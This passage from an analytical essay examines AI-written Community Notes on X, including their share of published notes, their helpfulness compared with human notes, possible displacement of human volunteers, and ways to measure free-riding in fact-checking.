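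X lets an AI writer with a hit rate of 10 percent submit up to 50 notes a day, and one with a hit rate of 20 percent submit up to 500. Human writers average a hit rate of 1.4 percent. Human raters still decide which AI notes X shows.

AI quickly came to write a large share of notes. An early analysis in the Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote between 5 and 10 percent of the notes that appeared each day. By early May 2026, according to Indicator, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent. Miller and colleagues report that a single system, built by their own team, wrote 52 percent in June. Much of the supply of notes now depends on one company, just as professional fact-checkers depended on Meta for much of their income.

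AI notes can compete with human ones. In the field test, an AI system wrote 1,614 notes and people wrote 1,332 on the same posts. Raters found 13 percent of the AI notes helpful, compared with 18 percent of the human ones, but the AI notes arrived later and so received fewer ratings. Even so, the system had a higher success rate than 85 percent of human writers. When the newer system at X and another writer both wrote notes on a post, the system's note came first 60 percent of the time.

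Making notes easier to write doesn't reduce the work of rating them. X's system is designed to save raters' time by predicting which notes will succeed and deleting unpromising ones after as few as three ratings. In June, its notes accounted for 52 percent of those published but used 22 percent of all ratings.

### Whether AI adds to human checking or replaces it

Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. The daily number of published notes rose 86 percent between September 2025 and September 2026. In June, 42 percent of posts with a published note had only AI notes, and 30 percent had only human ones.

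These figures are also consistent with AI notes displacing human ones. For every 100 notes X published before AI writers arrived, it now publishes 186. If its own AI system still writes 52 percent of them, everyone else writes about 89. Some of those come from other AI systems, so people now publish at least 11 percent fewer notes than a year earlier. AI may not be the reason, since human participation was already falling.

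The 42 percent of posts with only AI notes are equally hard to interpret. Miller and colleagues suggest that people saw the AI note, found it helpful and saw no need to write another. But some of them might have written one if the AI had not, in which case the AI note replaced a human one. That does no harm if the AI note is just as good, and it frees the volunteer to check something else. It becomes a problem if volunteers lose the habit of writing notes and nobody is left to cover the posts that AI systems miss.

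X could measure how AI writers affect the number of notes humans write by keeping AI writers away from a random sample of posts and counting the human notes those posts receive. Until it does, the growth in published notes is good evidence that AI has increased the total supply, but much weaker evidence that humans are supplying as many notes as before.

Users can also ask a chatbot for a fact-check. Indicator reports an estimate that people on X made almost 1.4 million such requests to Grok and Perplexity between March and September 2025. The answer mainly helps the person who asked, so it is closer to a private good than a published note is. But X also uses questions to Grok to help choose which posts it offers to AI note writers, so a question can lead to a published note.

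*As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes a study in which two chatbots accepted as true between 21 and 28 percent of the posts that Community Notes had found misleading. The study used chatbots from 2025, and newer ones are probably more accurate. Submissions of notes also fell substantially when Grok began answering questions on X in March 2025, according to the study. Users may have turned to Grok instead of writing notes, but other changes at the time could also explain the fall.

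In theory, making checking easier can increase or reduce the amount of false content in circulation, depending on how people respond. Professional fact-checkers also have cheaper tools, and 53 percent of those in the International Fact-Checking Network's survey had built AI into their work by 2025, but they covered fewer topics than the year before. Better tools evidently did not make up for lost income, although coverage might have shrunk further without the tools.

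### How much people would check without free-riding

None of these observations shows how much fact-checking doesn't happen because people free-ride. To find out, researchers would need to know which claims are worth checking and who would have checked them if nobody else could.

Suppose fact-checkers examine 20 claims out of 100, and each of the other 80 would take four hours to check. They are right to skip a claim if checking it would save its readers only one hour in total, but the public misses a valuable check if it would save them 40. The number of published checks is 20 in either case, so it doesn't show whether valuable checks are missing.

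A valuable check may be missing for reasons other than free-riding. Perhaps nobody suspected the claim, or the only person who did had no time to investigate it. A volunteer may also have written a good note that too few people rated. Some volunteers may not have written notes on posts that AFP had already checked because they knew about AFP's work, while others may never have seen those posts.

An experiment on X could isolate part of the free-riding effect. When contributors open a post, X could tell a random half of them that someone else is already preparing a note. If fewer people in that half wrote their own note than in the other half, the difference would show how strongly contributors rely on one another. The experiment would not measure free-riding among the millions of users who have never become contributors and may be leaving all of the checking to those who have.
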